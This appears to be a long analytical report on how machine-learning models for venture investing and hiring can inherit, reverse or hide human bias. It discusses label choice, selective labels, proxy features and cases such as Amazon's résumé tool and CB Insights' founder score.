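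Exaggerated stereotypes would explain the pattern. Lyonnet and Stern found that the traits investors overweighted were more common among the top 1% of companies by revenue than among the rest, so the stereotypes had some truth in them. They suggest that investors compare a new founder with the successful ones they remember, then overestimate how much any resemblance predicts success. They quote Paul Graham, co-founder of the accelerator Y Combinator: "I can be tricked by anyone who looks like Mark Zuckerberg."

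If they are right, the choice of label affects how much of the stereotype the model learns. A model trained on funding decisions copies the stereotype at its exaggerated size, while one trained on a clean measure of success reduces it to the real difference between the groups. With enough other features, the second model can also identify many of the founders who don't fit the stereotype.

### Survival as the label

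Most investors have no access to tax files, so they need another outcome they can observe for every company. Blohm, Antretter and colleagues (2020), in *It’s a Peoples Game, Isn’t It?!*, used survival. They studied 623 startups that had pitched to members of a large European business angel platform. Returns were known only for the 51 startups the angels had funded, which were too few to train a model.

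The researchers therefore had a computer check whether each startup still had a working website. An error, a blank page or a closing notice counted as the end of the company, and archived copies of the site gave the approximate date. This crude test may label a startup a failure if a larger firm buys it and shuts its website, even when the investors made a profit.

The researchers trained the model on the 572 startups that the angels had not funded. It then ranked the other 51 by their risk of closing, and the researchers formed imaginary portfolios from the safest ones. These earned an average of 7.26% a year, compared with 2.56% for the portfolios of 255 real angels who had each made at least three investments on the platform. The model put only 60% of comparable pairs in the right order. Experienced angels who showed little sign of three biases that the researchers measured earned an average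 of 22.75%.

Those three biases were a preference for companies close to home, overconfidence and an excessive fear of losses. None of them concerns the founder's gender or ethnicity, but accounts for a wider audience also discussed these. Luleå University of Technology's *AI or human* (2020) reports that novice angels were more likely to pass over women and founders with a foreign background. MBA Depot's *Do Algorithms Make Better — and Fairer — Investments Than Angel Investors?*, which summarises a Harvard Business Review article on the experiment, says the algorithm "may have made less biased choices" on race and gender.

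The comparison of returns can't support that conclusion. Both accounts describe the algorithm as choosing among 623 deals, but the portfolios contained only startups that angels had already funded. Higher returns therefore don't show how the model would have treated founders the angels turned down.

Luleå University of Technology reports that Malin Malmström, a professor there who worked on the Harvard Business Review article, argued that if women had been refused money or given less of it, and their companies had done worse as a result, the algorithm would carry this forward. The problem she describes is in the label itself, as in the second row of the table above, where investors' refusals lower women's success rate from 6.5% to 5.75%.

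The experiment limits this problem because none of the 572 startups in the training data had money from the platform's angels, so those angels' choices could not have affected which ones survived. Other people's funding choices could still have affected survival. The capital a startup had before it came to the platform was the second strongest of 42 predictors of survival. Some of that money may have been the founders' own, but founders' savings can also reflect unequal treatment. A survival model would correctly learn that firms with little starting capital, like many of the Black-owned firms that Fairlie and colleagues followed, are riskier, and would recommend against giving them the money they lack.

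Blohm and colleagues nonetheless treat their algorithm as a "mostly unbiased benchmark" against which to judge people. Levy and Liguori (2021) argue in a four-page rejoinder, *Algorithms and venture investment decisions*, that algorithms, like people, have biases, often with systemic roots, even when their makers have the best intentions. The two sides are partly discussing different things. An algorithm that ranks companies by their risk of closing has no preference for local companies and no aversion to losses, so it is a reasonable benchmark for the biases that the experiment measured. But its scores may still be unfair to founders whose companies closed for lack of money. The rejoinder presents no new test, but its argument on this point is sound.

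### Success measured by later funding

Some recent work again counts funding as success. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tests how well LLMs can pick out successful founders from anonymous profiles. It contains 9,000 founders, mostly of US companies started between 2010 and 2018, and 810 of them count as successful. A founder is successful if the company went public or was acquired at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. A founder is unsuccessful if the company initially raised between $100,000 and $4 million but had no exit or substantial further funding within eight years.

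Under these rules, a company counts as a success if investors give it enough money. A company that raised $1 million, became profitable and never needed more would count as a failure. For companies that reach the threshold by raising money, the label works as in the last row of the table, where nobody succeeds without investors. Sales and flotations above $500 million depend less directly on investors, but few companies are likely to reach that value without outside capital.

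The LLMs in this test made predictions from profiles, and the labels were used to rank them, not to train them. But a firm that chooses its software by such a ranking still gets the model that best matches the labels. Chen and colleagues report that most of the nine LLMs did better than human benchmarks such as leading VC firms, but part of what they predicted better was where other investors would put very large sums.

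*The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a label based only on funding. Its system, built on PitchBook data, predicts whether a startup that has just raised an angel or seed round will raise a Series A, usually the first large round, within twelve months. The period is fixed so that older companies don't get more time to succeed than younger ones, but it could add to a bias. If investors ask women for more evidence before they commit, a woman's company might close its Series A in the fourteenth month and be counted as a failure.

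Such labels are attractive largely because the next round appears in the database within a year or so, while an exit typically takes eight to twelve years. It is also reasonable for a seed investor to care about the next round, since many startups run out of money without one.

Even an impartial investor can have a reason to use a biased label. Suppose a seed investor thinks women's companies are as good as men's, but later investors are reluctant to fund women's companies. An accurate forecast of the next round will then score women's companies lower. If the seed investor follows that forecast to protect the firm's money, the later investors' bias also affects who gets seed funding, even though the seed investor doesn't share it.

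How much bias enters this way depends on the funding round. Cassion and colleagues cite research by Guzman and Kacperczyk on startups in California and Massachusetts, which found that women were 65% less likely than men to get funding at early stages and 35% less likely at later ones, when investors had clear signs of growth. Bias may not explain all of either gap, but a model that predicts a late round probably has less bias to copy than one that predicts the first round.

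## Learning only from companies that were funded

Most records of how startups turned out cover only companies that raised money. Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, used Crunchbase data on 34,902 US financing rounds to train models that predict which companies will go public. One type of model put 55% more money into companies that later went public than an investor choosing at random would have. But every company in the data had already found an investor, so the test can't show how well the model would choose among founders whom every investor had turned down.

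This is the selective labels problem, in which the data include outcomes only for the cases people selected. Other data can fill part of the gap. The French tax files show what companies earned without venture capital, and a working website shows that a company survived without it. Neither shows how a company would have done with the money it didn't get, which is what an investor wants to know.

Researchers can judge some investment decisions without knowing how unfunded companies would have performed. *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* (Davenport, 2022) followed startups from the top 100 US accelerators and incubators, and compared the ones that venture capitalists backed with other uses of the money, such as a stock market index fund. About half the investments were predictably worse than the alternatives, at a cost of more than $900 million. This comparison can identify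 companies that investors should have refused, but not companies they should have funded.

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained only on funded companies can reverse the bias of the investors who chose them instead of copying it.

### How a higher bar can raise women's scores

Their main example is police searches. Officers learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching him. If biased officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, a larger share of those searches finds nothing. A model trained on the results then rates Black pedestrians as less likely to carry contraband than it would if the officers had been fair. The same reasoning applies to biased investors, although they demand stronger evidence from women and so produce fewer examples, not more.

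The earlier example of 800 companies led by men and 200 led by women gave every funded company the same 20% chance of success. Suppose instead that companies differ, and that investors can recognise the better ones when they meet the founders. In each group, 5% of companies have a 30% chance of success if funded, another 5% have a 10% chance, and the rest have none. Nothing in the database distinguishes the three kinds of company.

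Investors fund 80 companies led by men: the 40 with a 30% chance of success and the 40 with a 10% chance. Twelve of the first group and 4 of the second succeed, 16 in all, or 20%. Investors set a higher bar for women and fund only the ten strongest companies led by women, of which 3, or 30%, succeed. If they had used the same bar for both groups, they would have funded 20 companies led by women and 4 would have succeeded, also 20%.

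A model trained on the funded companies to predict success from the leader's gender alone therefore scores men at 0.20 and women at 0.30. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, because greater bias against a group leads to higher scores for that group.

The general argument is short. Investors fund a man if they put his company's chance of success at *c* or more, and a woman if they put it at *c* + *t* or more, where *t* measures the bias. Let *m* be the average chance of success, with funding, for all companies in a group that look the same in the database. Let *d* be the amount by which an investor's private information moves a particular company above or below that average. Then

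score = *m* + average of *d* among companies with *d* ≥ *c* + *t* − *m*

In the example, *m* is 2% for both groups, *d* is 28 percentage points for the strongest companies and 8 points for the next strongest, and *c* is 10%. Without bias, the cut-off for *d* is 8 points, so investors fund both kinds. Their average *d* is 18 points, which gives a score of 20%. If *t* is 15 points, the cut-off rises to 23 points and investors fund only the strongest companies, which gives a score of 30%. Raising *t* removes only the funded companies with the lowest *d*, so the score can't fall.

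This doesn't make the model accurate or fair. If investors funded everyone, 2% of companies in each group would succeed, so both scores are much too high and the women's score is further off. With a cut-off of 0.25, a firm would consider all 200 women and none of the 800 men, although the two groups are equally likely to succeed. The result means only that women's scores are at least as high as they would have been with less biased investors, and in other cases women may not outrank men.

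Conversely, Rambachan and Roth point out that a model could disadvantage a group that decision-makers had held to a lower standard. Nobody has shown that investors accepted weaker companies than usual during the 2020 surge in funding for Black founders, but if they did, a model trained on those deals would score Black founders lower.

### The same bias with three labels

The reversal occurs only if the model learns from the outcomes of funded companies. Rambachan and Roth prove that the model inherits the bias under two other common ways of setting up the data. The table applies all three setups to the example.

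| What the model predicts | Men's score | Women's score, same bar | Women's score, higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, among funded companies | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Funding, among all companies | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Funding and success, among all companies | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |

The label in the last row is easy to create by accident. A firm might list every company that pitched to it and mark any without a recorded exit as a failure. Refused companies then count as failures even though they never got a chance to succeed, and women are refused more often.

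Rambachan and Roth tested all three cases on records of more than 350,000 searches by New York police between 2008 and 2013. They kept some searches and treated the rest as if they had never happened, using a lower bar for searching Black pedestrians each time. They also hid the officer's stated reason for the stop from the model. As the simulated bias increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. The effect therefore persists with real features and limited data. Because the researchers imposed the bias themselves, the test doesn't show that real officers, or investors, behave as the theory assumes.

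### Where the reversal breaks down

The theory holds only if investors know something that helps predict success and isn't in the database. If the database recorded whatever makes the strongest companies strong, the training data would show equally strong women and men succeeding equally often. Commercial databases rarely record investors' gut feelings about founders, but those feelings may not predict success.

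The bias must also take the form of a higher bar for women. Investors who dislike women set such a bar, and so do investors who mistakenly underrate every woman by a similar amount. But stereotypes can also change which women investors choose. If investors favour the women who most resemble the successful men they remember, the women they fund won't necessarily be the strongest. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes may lead to different results. This matters for venture deals, where mistaken beliefs probably explain more of the bias than dislike does.

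Some founders miss out on funding for reasons unrelated to their companies. Suppose investors would fund all 20 promising women, but half of them, at random, never get a meeting because they know nobody to introduce them. Of the ten who get funding, five have a 30% chance of success and five have a 10% chance, and two succeed. The model then gives women a score of 0.20, the same as men. It doesn't copy the exclusion, but its scores don't correct for it either. This probably describes part of what happens in venture capital, since most completed deals begin with an introduction.

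Investors may also be worse at judging founders from unfamiliar groups. Random errors alone don't undo the reversal if they are unrelated to the company's quality and follow a fairly ordinary distribution. But if investors make larger errors about one group, they may fund its weaker companies by mistake. Cook, Marx and Yimfor think Black partners are better at judging Black founders, so a model trained mostly on other partners' deals could learn to give those founders lower scores.

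Even a well-chosen company can fail for lack of support. If later investors and customers treated the ten women so much worse that their chance of success halved from 30% to 15%, the model would score women below men. The theory rules this out by assuming that the outcome is free of bias. That assumption is doubtful in venture capital, since success usually depends on raising several more rounds.

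The small number of examples is a further difficulty. With ten companies and a true success rate of 30%, chance alone will produce two or fewer successes 38% of the time, erasing the women's apparent advantage. Many models also shrink the weight of any feature with little data behind it. If all-female teams made up one in twenty of the rounds that Bissoto used, they would account for about 1,745 rounds. At the overall rate of 7%, only about 120 of those would belong to companies that went public, and several might come from the same company.

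Hiding the founder's gender from the model may also weaken the reversal. In the example, a model with no information about gender gives everyone the same score of 19/90, or 0.21, so the women's stronger record slightly raises every man's score. If other features reveal gender almost perfectly, the reversal remains. Rambachan and Roth show that between these extremes, greater bias can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

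The outcome tests from France and AngelList suggest that some investors set a higher bar for women, so a model trained on success among funded companies might favour women. But I expect the effect to be weak in most deal data, because the model would have few women to learn from and its success label would partly depend on how later investors treated them.

### A month in which everyone got a loan

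In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied an Asian lender whose loans averaged about $450. Its staff normally assessed each application, but for one month the lender approved everybody. The data therefore included outcomes for applicants the staff would normally have rejected, and no venture investor has the equivalent for companies it turned down.

The researchers used 311,200 earlier applications to estimate how gender affected staff decisions. Staff favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because they believed women were better credit risks. Women did default less often, but staff favoured them more than this justified, and removing either bias would have raised the lender's expected profit.

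The researchers then simulated the loan decisions staff would have made without these biases. They trained models on the repayment records of approved borrowers and tested them on part of the data from the month in which everyone got a loan. They measured what share of the people who would repay were approved, which is called the true positive rate. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was for women than for men.

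| Biases in the approvals | Gap in staff decisions | Gap in the trained model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both preference and belief | 9.69 | 7.49 |
| Belief only | 6.94 | 6.20 |
| Preference only | 5.14 | 7.43 |
| Neither | 2.48 | 5.57 |

The model had a smaller gap than the staff whose decisions it was trained on, and its expected profit was about 11% higher. The gap fell the most for new applicants, who, like first-time founders, have no repayment record. It was 12.31 points with staff and 6.86 with the model.

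Removing both biases narrowed the staff's gap by 7.21 points but the model's by only 1.92, so the model inherited only a small part of the bias. Most of the model's gap remained when there was no bias to inherit, and this remaining gap was more than twice the gap in unbiased staff decisions. The size of a gap in a model's output is therefore poor evidence of how much bias the model inherited from people.

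Removing the bias made the model favour women less, which is the opposite of what reversal would produce. If staff approved women on weaker evidence, the approved women should have repaid less reliably than they otherwise would, and the bias should have made the model favour women less. Reversal probably didn't appear because the simulated approvals depended only on recorded facts and random chance, not on the private information that drives it.

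### Learning from inconsistent decisions

A model can also improve on biased people's decisions because those people are inconsistent. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) sets out a theory in which a recruiter can interview one of two applicants. He dislikes people like the first, who would pass the interview 60% of the time, and favours people like the second, who would pass 30% of the time. But he sometimes chooses the first anyway because of his mood or other chance factors. The database counts applicants who were not interviewed as failures, as in the last row of the table of labels above.

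If the better applicant succeeds 60% of the time when chosen, the other succeeds 30% of the time, and the recruiter chooses the better one 40% of the time, the success rates in the database will be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the better type of applicant and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the other. A model trained on these records always recommends the better applicant. If the recruiter chooses the better applicant only 20% of the time, the rates are 0.12 and 0.24, and the model always recommends the worse one. Following the model then reduces the better applicant's chance of being chosen from one in five to zero. The two rates are equal when the recruiter chooses the better applicant one third of the time, and below that the model recommends the worse one.

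Even when the model makes the right choice, it underestimates the difference. In the first case, the better applicant appears 1.33 times as likely to pass but is actually twice as likely. Inconsistency usually reduces a model's bias but doesn't eliminate it.

If both applicants would pass equally often, the break-even point is one half, so a model trained on any biased recruiter's records will always choose the type he favours. Inconsistency can help a woman whose company is clearly better than the men's, but with this label it doesn't help a woman whose company is just as good.

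Cowgill tested the idea at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand earlier applications to predict who would get a job offer. The algorithm read the text of each résumé and generally had no demographic data or names. It scored about 40,000 new applicants over roughly a year and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of these 800 and left the rest to its usual recruiters. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

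The algorithm selected some applicants for interview whom the recruiters would have rejected. These applicants passed 37% of the time, and were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they wrote and deleted more code, which is a crude measure of productivity.

Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious universities and people without a referral. The gains came from applicants whom recruiters had assessed inconsistently, as the theory predicts. However, the March 2020 draft gives no figures for women or minorities, and its sections on the role of noise and on differences between applicants are empty. Random assignment makes the evidence on hiring quality strong, but the evidence that inconsistency caused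 the improvement is weaker.

The experiment also shows why one shouldn't judge a model by its weights alone. An algorithm that deducts points for inexperience can still help inexperienced applicants if recruiters would have deducted more. Similarly, a negative weight on female founders doesn't prove that a model treats women worse than the partners it replaces.

Investors are inconsistent. Those in Zhang's experiment changed their ratings as they tired, and disagreed with one another about women's prospects. In Cowgill's theory, disagreement between people helps a model correct bias as much as inconsistency within one person does, so a model trained on many firms' deals has a better chance of correcting a bias than one trained on a single firm's. The earlier version, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), warns that experts may be too consistent to provide good training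 data. Cowgill also suggests that decisions may vary enough for a model to correct a bias about someone's degree subject, but not one about race or gender.

### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

A firm can deliberately collect the outcomes it lacks instead of relying on accidents. A model that only exploits past data picks whoever has the highest predicted chance of success, while one that also explores gives extra credit to people whose chances are uncertain, because choosing them will improve later predictions.

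Suppose 16 of 80 funded men and 2 of 10 funded women have succeeded. A model that only exploits past results gives both groups a score of 20%. But ten cases leave much more room for error than eighty. The upper end of the usual 95% range is about 29% for men and 45% for women, so a model that ranks people by the upper end will choose a woman next. As more outcomes come in, the range narrows and this advantage shrinks, and women lose it if they turn out to do worse.

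Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compared the two approaches using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained both models on applicants the company had interviewed, with "was hired" as the label. The exploring model gave extra credit for any unusual combination of features, including education, work history, race and gender. Both models had to select as many people as the company's recruiters did.

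| Who made the selection | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model that only exploits | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model that also explores | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic and 34% were women. The model that only exploited past data more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates while raising the share of women. A model's effect on women therefore doesn't predict its effect on ethnic minorities, even when the company, data and method are the same.

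The exploring model selected far more Black and Hispanic candidates than the model that only exploits, and its hiring rate was only slightly lower. This suggests that the model that only exploits was passing over many people the company would have wanted. In Axios' *When robots are recruiters*, Li said of such models, "This approach works if you think history is complete." When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

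The models' hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred these applicants' chances from those of similar people who did get an interview. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had rejected weaker candidates using information missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much stricter than others, but applicants who got past the strict ones were no more likely to be hired than those who got past the lenient ones. This suggests that the recruiters had no useful private information, which supports the estimates.

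It also means that one condition for bias reversal was missing. These recruiters never met the applicants, much as a VC analyst may reject a company after reading only its pitch deck. Reversal is more plausible later, once partners have met the founders.

The study has two other limits. The researchers ran the models on old records, so they could update the models only with data on people the company had interviewed. Managers decided who got a job, so any bias they had remains in the label.

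Li and colleagues mention investing as a similar problem, but exploration is much more expensive there. An interview takes employees a few hours, while an investment can cost millions and take a decade to show a result. A VC firm could explore for less money by meeting founders its model would normally filter out. But the first outcome it could record would be whether its partners wanted to invest, and training on that would teach the model the partners' preferences again.

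A firm can also follow the people it rejects. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment published by Monash University, tracked applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment tool predicted their success substantially better than recruiters did. An engineer rejected by one employer will usually find work at another, so researchers can still observe their career. A VC firm can likewise track startups that it refused and other investors funded, but it can't learn this way how founders whom every investor refused would have done with funding.

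## Features that stand in for gender and ethnicity

If a VC firm hides gender from its model by deleting that column, the remaining data still includes each founder's university, past employers, career dates and industry. Men and women can differ on all of these, so each can act as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Protected attributes are traits, such as gender and ethnicity, on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment.

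### A school in place of gender

In the earlier example of 1,000 startups, investors fund 10% of the 800 companies led by men and 5% of the 200 led by women. Suppose that 40% of the men and 10% of the women attended elite schools, and that the investors ignore where founders went to school.

| Founder's school | Led by men | Led by women | Funded in total | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 320 (32 funded) | 20 (1 funded) | 33 of 340 | 9.7% |
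| Other | 480 (48 funded) | 180 (9 funded) | 57 of 660 | 8.6% |

A model trained to predict funding from a founder's school alone gives elite graduates a 9.7% chance of funding and everyone else 8.6%. Attending an elite school didn't help anyone raise money, and elite graduates score higher only because 94% of them are men, compared with 73% of the other founders.

Hiding gender from the model brings men's and women's average scores closer together, but it can make selection more unequal. Men now average 9.1% and women 8.7%, compared with 10% and 5% from a model given the founder's gender. But if a firm uses the scores to rank companies and considers only the elite graduates, it selects 40% of the men and 10% of the women, a ratio of four to one, compared with the investors' two to one. If the firm then has money for 90 of these 340 companies and picks them at random, about five will be led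 by women, whereas the investors backed ten. The model that hides gender has an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance.

How much harm the proxy does depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 8% everyone would pass and the gap would vanish.

Weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. Suppose three features, such as a career gap, a consumer product and membership of a certain professional network, each appear in the records of 30% of women and 10% of men. Each alone is weak evidence of gender. If they occur independently within each gender, all three appear together for about 5.4 of the 200 women and 0.8 of the 800 men, so a founder with all three is a woman 87% of the time. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect, but real databases also hold far more than three. The model can penalize women without inferring anyone's gender, by giving each of the three features a slightly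 negative weight.

Deleting the proxies one by one therefore tends to work poorly. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, describes a lender that bans postcodes and attendance at a women's college. The trained model then uses other features that correlate with race and sex, perhaps slightly less well, and if the lender bans those too, it uses others. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, consider this almost inevitable when the hidden trait helps to predict the label in a way that no permitted feature captures more directly.

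The label "was funded" meets that condition wherever investors reacted to gender itself. No data about the business can explain those decisions more directly than gender does, because the business was not the reason for them. If the label is instead revenue after five years, and women's companies earn less mainly because women more often start them in low-revenue sectors, a proxy for gender adds little to a model that already includes the sector. So a firm can sometimes reduce the use of proxies by adding relevant features, but this works much better with a clean label than with a record of investors' choices.

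### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known case comes from hiring. For the Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) drew on five people with inside knowledge of a project Amazon began in 2014. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models covered some 50,000 terms from past résumés and rated candidates from one to five stars.

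By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants had, and gave higher scores to résumés with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

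Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. One reason is that people checking for gender bias would look for the word "women's" but would rarely think to look for a verb like "executed".

Dastin says the bias arose because the models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, but that imbalance alone can't explain it. In the example above, if investors had funded 10% of the men and 10% of the women, a model trained on their decisions would score both groups equally, although men outnumber women four to one. An imbalance lowers women's scores only if the women in the records also did worse, or if the model rewards resemblance to the typical past applicant. Dastin doesn't report which outcome the models were trained to predict, so the case doesn't show whether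 they copied the bias of Amazon's recruiters. It is good evidence, though, that a model can penalise women through ordinary words.

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

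### Scoring the founder or the business

CB Insights, a market intelligence company, sells investors a score for startup teams that uses similar features. The score is called Management Mosaic, and the company markets it as a credit score for founders. According to Tech Brew's *An AI tool meant to reduce bias in investing could exacerbate it*, CB Insights trained the model on the résumés of managers at companies with notable acquisitions, stock market flotations or large amounts of venture funding. The features include a person's university, level of education and past employers, how early they joined a successful company, and "network quality", an estimate based on the people they probably know.

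Leaving race and gender out of the training data doesn't guarantee that an algorithm ignores them, as the school example shows. Anand Sanwal, the chief executive, gave that omission as the reason when he told Tech Brew that the algorithm "doesn't really care" about demographics. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, counted four proxies among the six signals that CB Insights had made public: past employers, university, level of education and network quality. Early jobs at successful companies are probably another, since Tech Brew notes that these have mostly gone to White or Asian men.

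CB Insights uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each score among the features that went into it. The method can show that a founder's university added eight points, but not how many of those points come from the university's correlation with gender, because it assigns no points to features left out of the model. To find out whether women score lower, CB Insights would have to look up the founders' gender and compare the scores.

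Sanwal said there was no evidence of bias in the results, but CB Insights had not commissioned an outside audit or an impact assessment, so his statement is weak evidence. The critics quoted by Tech Brew had not tested the product either, and nobody outside the company knows how large any gap is. Sanwal's comparison with current practice is a stronger argument. Investors who rely on introductions consider only people their contacts know, and a score can show them founders they would never have met. That may be true even if the score favours well-connected founders.

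Social Capital, a Silicon Valley VC firm, tried leaving the founder's background out of the first decision. Marinova (2017), in *Social Capital Will Let Data Decide Where It Invests*, describes how founders skipped the pitch meeting and instead filled in a questionnaire and submitted business figures, such as revenue and customer usage data, or gave the firm access to their cloud services. In a private trial, the firm evaluated nearly 3,000 companies and agreed to fund several dozen in 12 countries. Of the funded companies' chief executives, 42% were women and a majority were not White.

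Marinova compares the 42%, which is a share of companies, with women's 2.19% share of US venture funding in 2016, which is a share of money. A fairer comparison would be with the share of women among the 3,000 applicants, which Marinova doesn't give. If that share was also about 42%, the system treated men and women alike rather than favouring women. The figure for ethnicity is even harder to interpret, because in many countries most founders are not White.

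The trial also changed two things at once, because Social Capital used different features and let anyone apply without an introduction. The open application process may have mattered more than the scoring. The results would in any case have been slow to appear. Axios' *Chamath Palihapitiya burns down what he built* (2018) reports that Social Capital stopped raising money from outside investors less than a year after launching the programme publicly.

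Business figures can also act as proxies for gender and ethnicity. A company whose founder raised less money at the start has usually spent less on finding customers, so its revenue partly reflects how earlier investors treated the founder. Usage data can show that most of a product's customers are women, which makes it more likely that the founder is a woman. But revenue is more directly connected to a company's value than the founder's university is. The main limit is that many pre-seed companies do not have business figures yet.

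### Loan models that saw neither gender nor race

The clearest measurements come from lending, where researchers can see who repaid. In *Crowds, Lending, Machine, and Bias*, Fu, Huang and Singh (2020) trained models on loans from 2007 and 2008 on Prosper, a US website where individuals lend to one another. The models predicted repayment from features such as income, debts and credit history.

Prosper did not record gender or race, so the researchers inferred them. They compared borrowers in occupations more than 75% female with those in occupations less than 25% female, and borrowers in places more than 75% Black with those in places less than 25% Black. The models used neither occupation nor location. The repayment rates in the table are derived from the approval and error rates that Fu and colleagues publish.

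| Borrowers | Repaid | Approved by the model | Approved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female occupations | 62% | 60% | 69% |
| Mostly male occupations | 73% | 75% | 69% |
| Mostly Black places | 67% | 70% | 67% |
| Places with few Black residents | 65% | 60% | 67% |

The models produced gaps for both gender and race without data on either. The racial gap favoured the mostly Black places, so we can't assume that a proxy will work against the group that usually faces discrimination.

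The approval gap by occupation also matches repayment more closely than the gap by race does. People in mostly female occupations repaid at a rate 11 percentage points lower, which accounts for most of the 15-point gap in approvals. They also had lower incomes and weaker credit records on average. For race, repayment differed by 2 points and approvals by 10. Both approval gaps remained among borrowers who repaid. In that group, the model would have approved 71% of people in mostly female occupations and 81% of people in mostly male ones.

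The model was trained to predict repayment, so it can't have copied these gaps from lenders' approval decisions the way a model trained on past funding would. But it learned only from loans that lenders had chosen to fund, so selective labels may have contributed. Because the groups are collections of jobs and places, the gaps may also be related to teaching or nursing itself and have little to do with being a woman. Fu and colleagues therefore call their evidence suggestive.

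They then removed the information about gender or race from the remaining features by replacing each one with a version that has the same distribution in both groups. For income, this could be a borrower's rank within their own group, so that a woman who earns more than 80% of the women gets the same value as a man who earns more than 80% of the men. If the features carry no information about gender, alone or in combination, a score calculated from them can't either.

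The correction closed nearly all of the gap in approvals. Over 500 repetitions, it lowered the AUC by an average of 2.1% for gender, from 0.717 to 0.702, and by 0.5% for race. The researchers found no significant difference in lenders' returns. They say performance fell so little because either the features had little to do with gender and race, or gender and race had little to do with repayment. Where both connections are strong, performance would fall more.

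The loss of accuracy could be larger for a model trained on past funding and still matter less. If investors favoured men, information about gender helps to predict their decisions. A corrected model will match those decisions less well, partly because it reproduces less of their bias.

The correction has two drawbacks. It gave borrowers in mostly female occupations the same approval rate as those in mostly male ones, although fewer of them repaid, and people disagree about whether that is fair. It also requires knowing or estimating each person's gender or race. A VC firm that never records its founders' gender, in the hope of treating them equally, can't use this method to remove proxies for gender.

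### Identity in the way people write

Someone can inspect the numbers and categories in loan records one at a time, but clues to a founder's gender or ethnicity may be spread through the wording of the pitch decks and call transcripts that VC firms give to LLMs.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether such clues affect a model's answers. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity and age were on record. They then added a new user question to the end of each conversation, with the same wording for everyone. Some questions asked what starting salary the user should request, and gave the job, company, location, education and experience. Others concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits and politically charged facts. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking,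 so any consistent difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation.

Both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen3, recommended lower starting salaries to users from ethnic minorities than to White users with the same qualifications. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average difference was just over $400, which is small for a salary. But in some of the five subjects, the models' answers differed between groups on more than half of the individual questions.

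Style may not be the whole cause. Some users probably mentioned their gender or ethnicity outright, and many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, so users' opinions may also have influenced the models. Kearney and colleagues did not separate these clues, but they cite work by Hofmann and colleagues that isolates dialect. Given a defendant's tweets, models chose harsher sentences for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English. Another study they cite found no significant difference between the two dialects when models recommended universities and places to live.

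None of these experiments involved startups, and much better models have since replaced the two that Kearney and colleagues tested. A pitch deck is also more formal than a chat, and founders increasingly have AI write theirs, which may remove some personal style. Call transcripts keep more of it. The experiments do show that removing the name from a document doesn't guarantee that an LLM will treat its author as anonymous. A firm can't fix this by adjusting a list of features, as Fu and colleagues did, because a text has no such list. LLMs can also have biases that don't come from the firm's deal data, such as a preference for elite universities.

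### When a predictor counts as a proxy

Revenue, industry and experience all correlate with gender to some degree, so an investor who ruled out every feature that does would have almost none left to use. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that a programmer who wants to remove all proxies for race must first define what a proxy is, and that no definition is obvious.

Prince and Schwarcz propose a statistical test for why a feature is useful. Prince gives an example in a talk, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (Prince, 2020). In a car insurer's model, shopping at a men's clothing store predicts claims. Clothes don't affect driving, and the feature works because it identifies men, so it should stop predicting claims once the model also includes the driver's gender.

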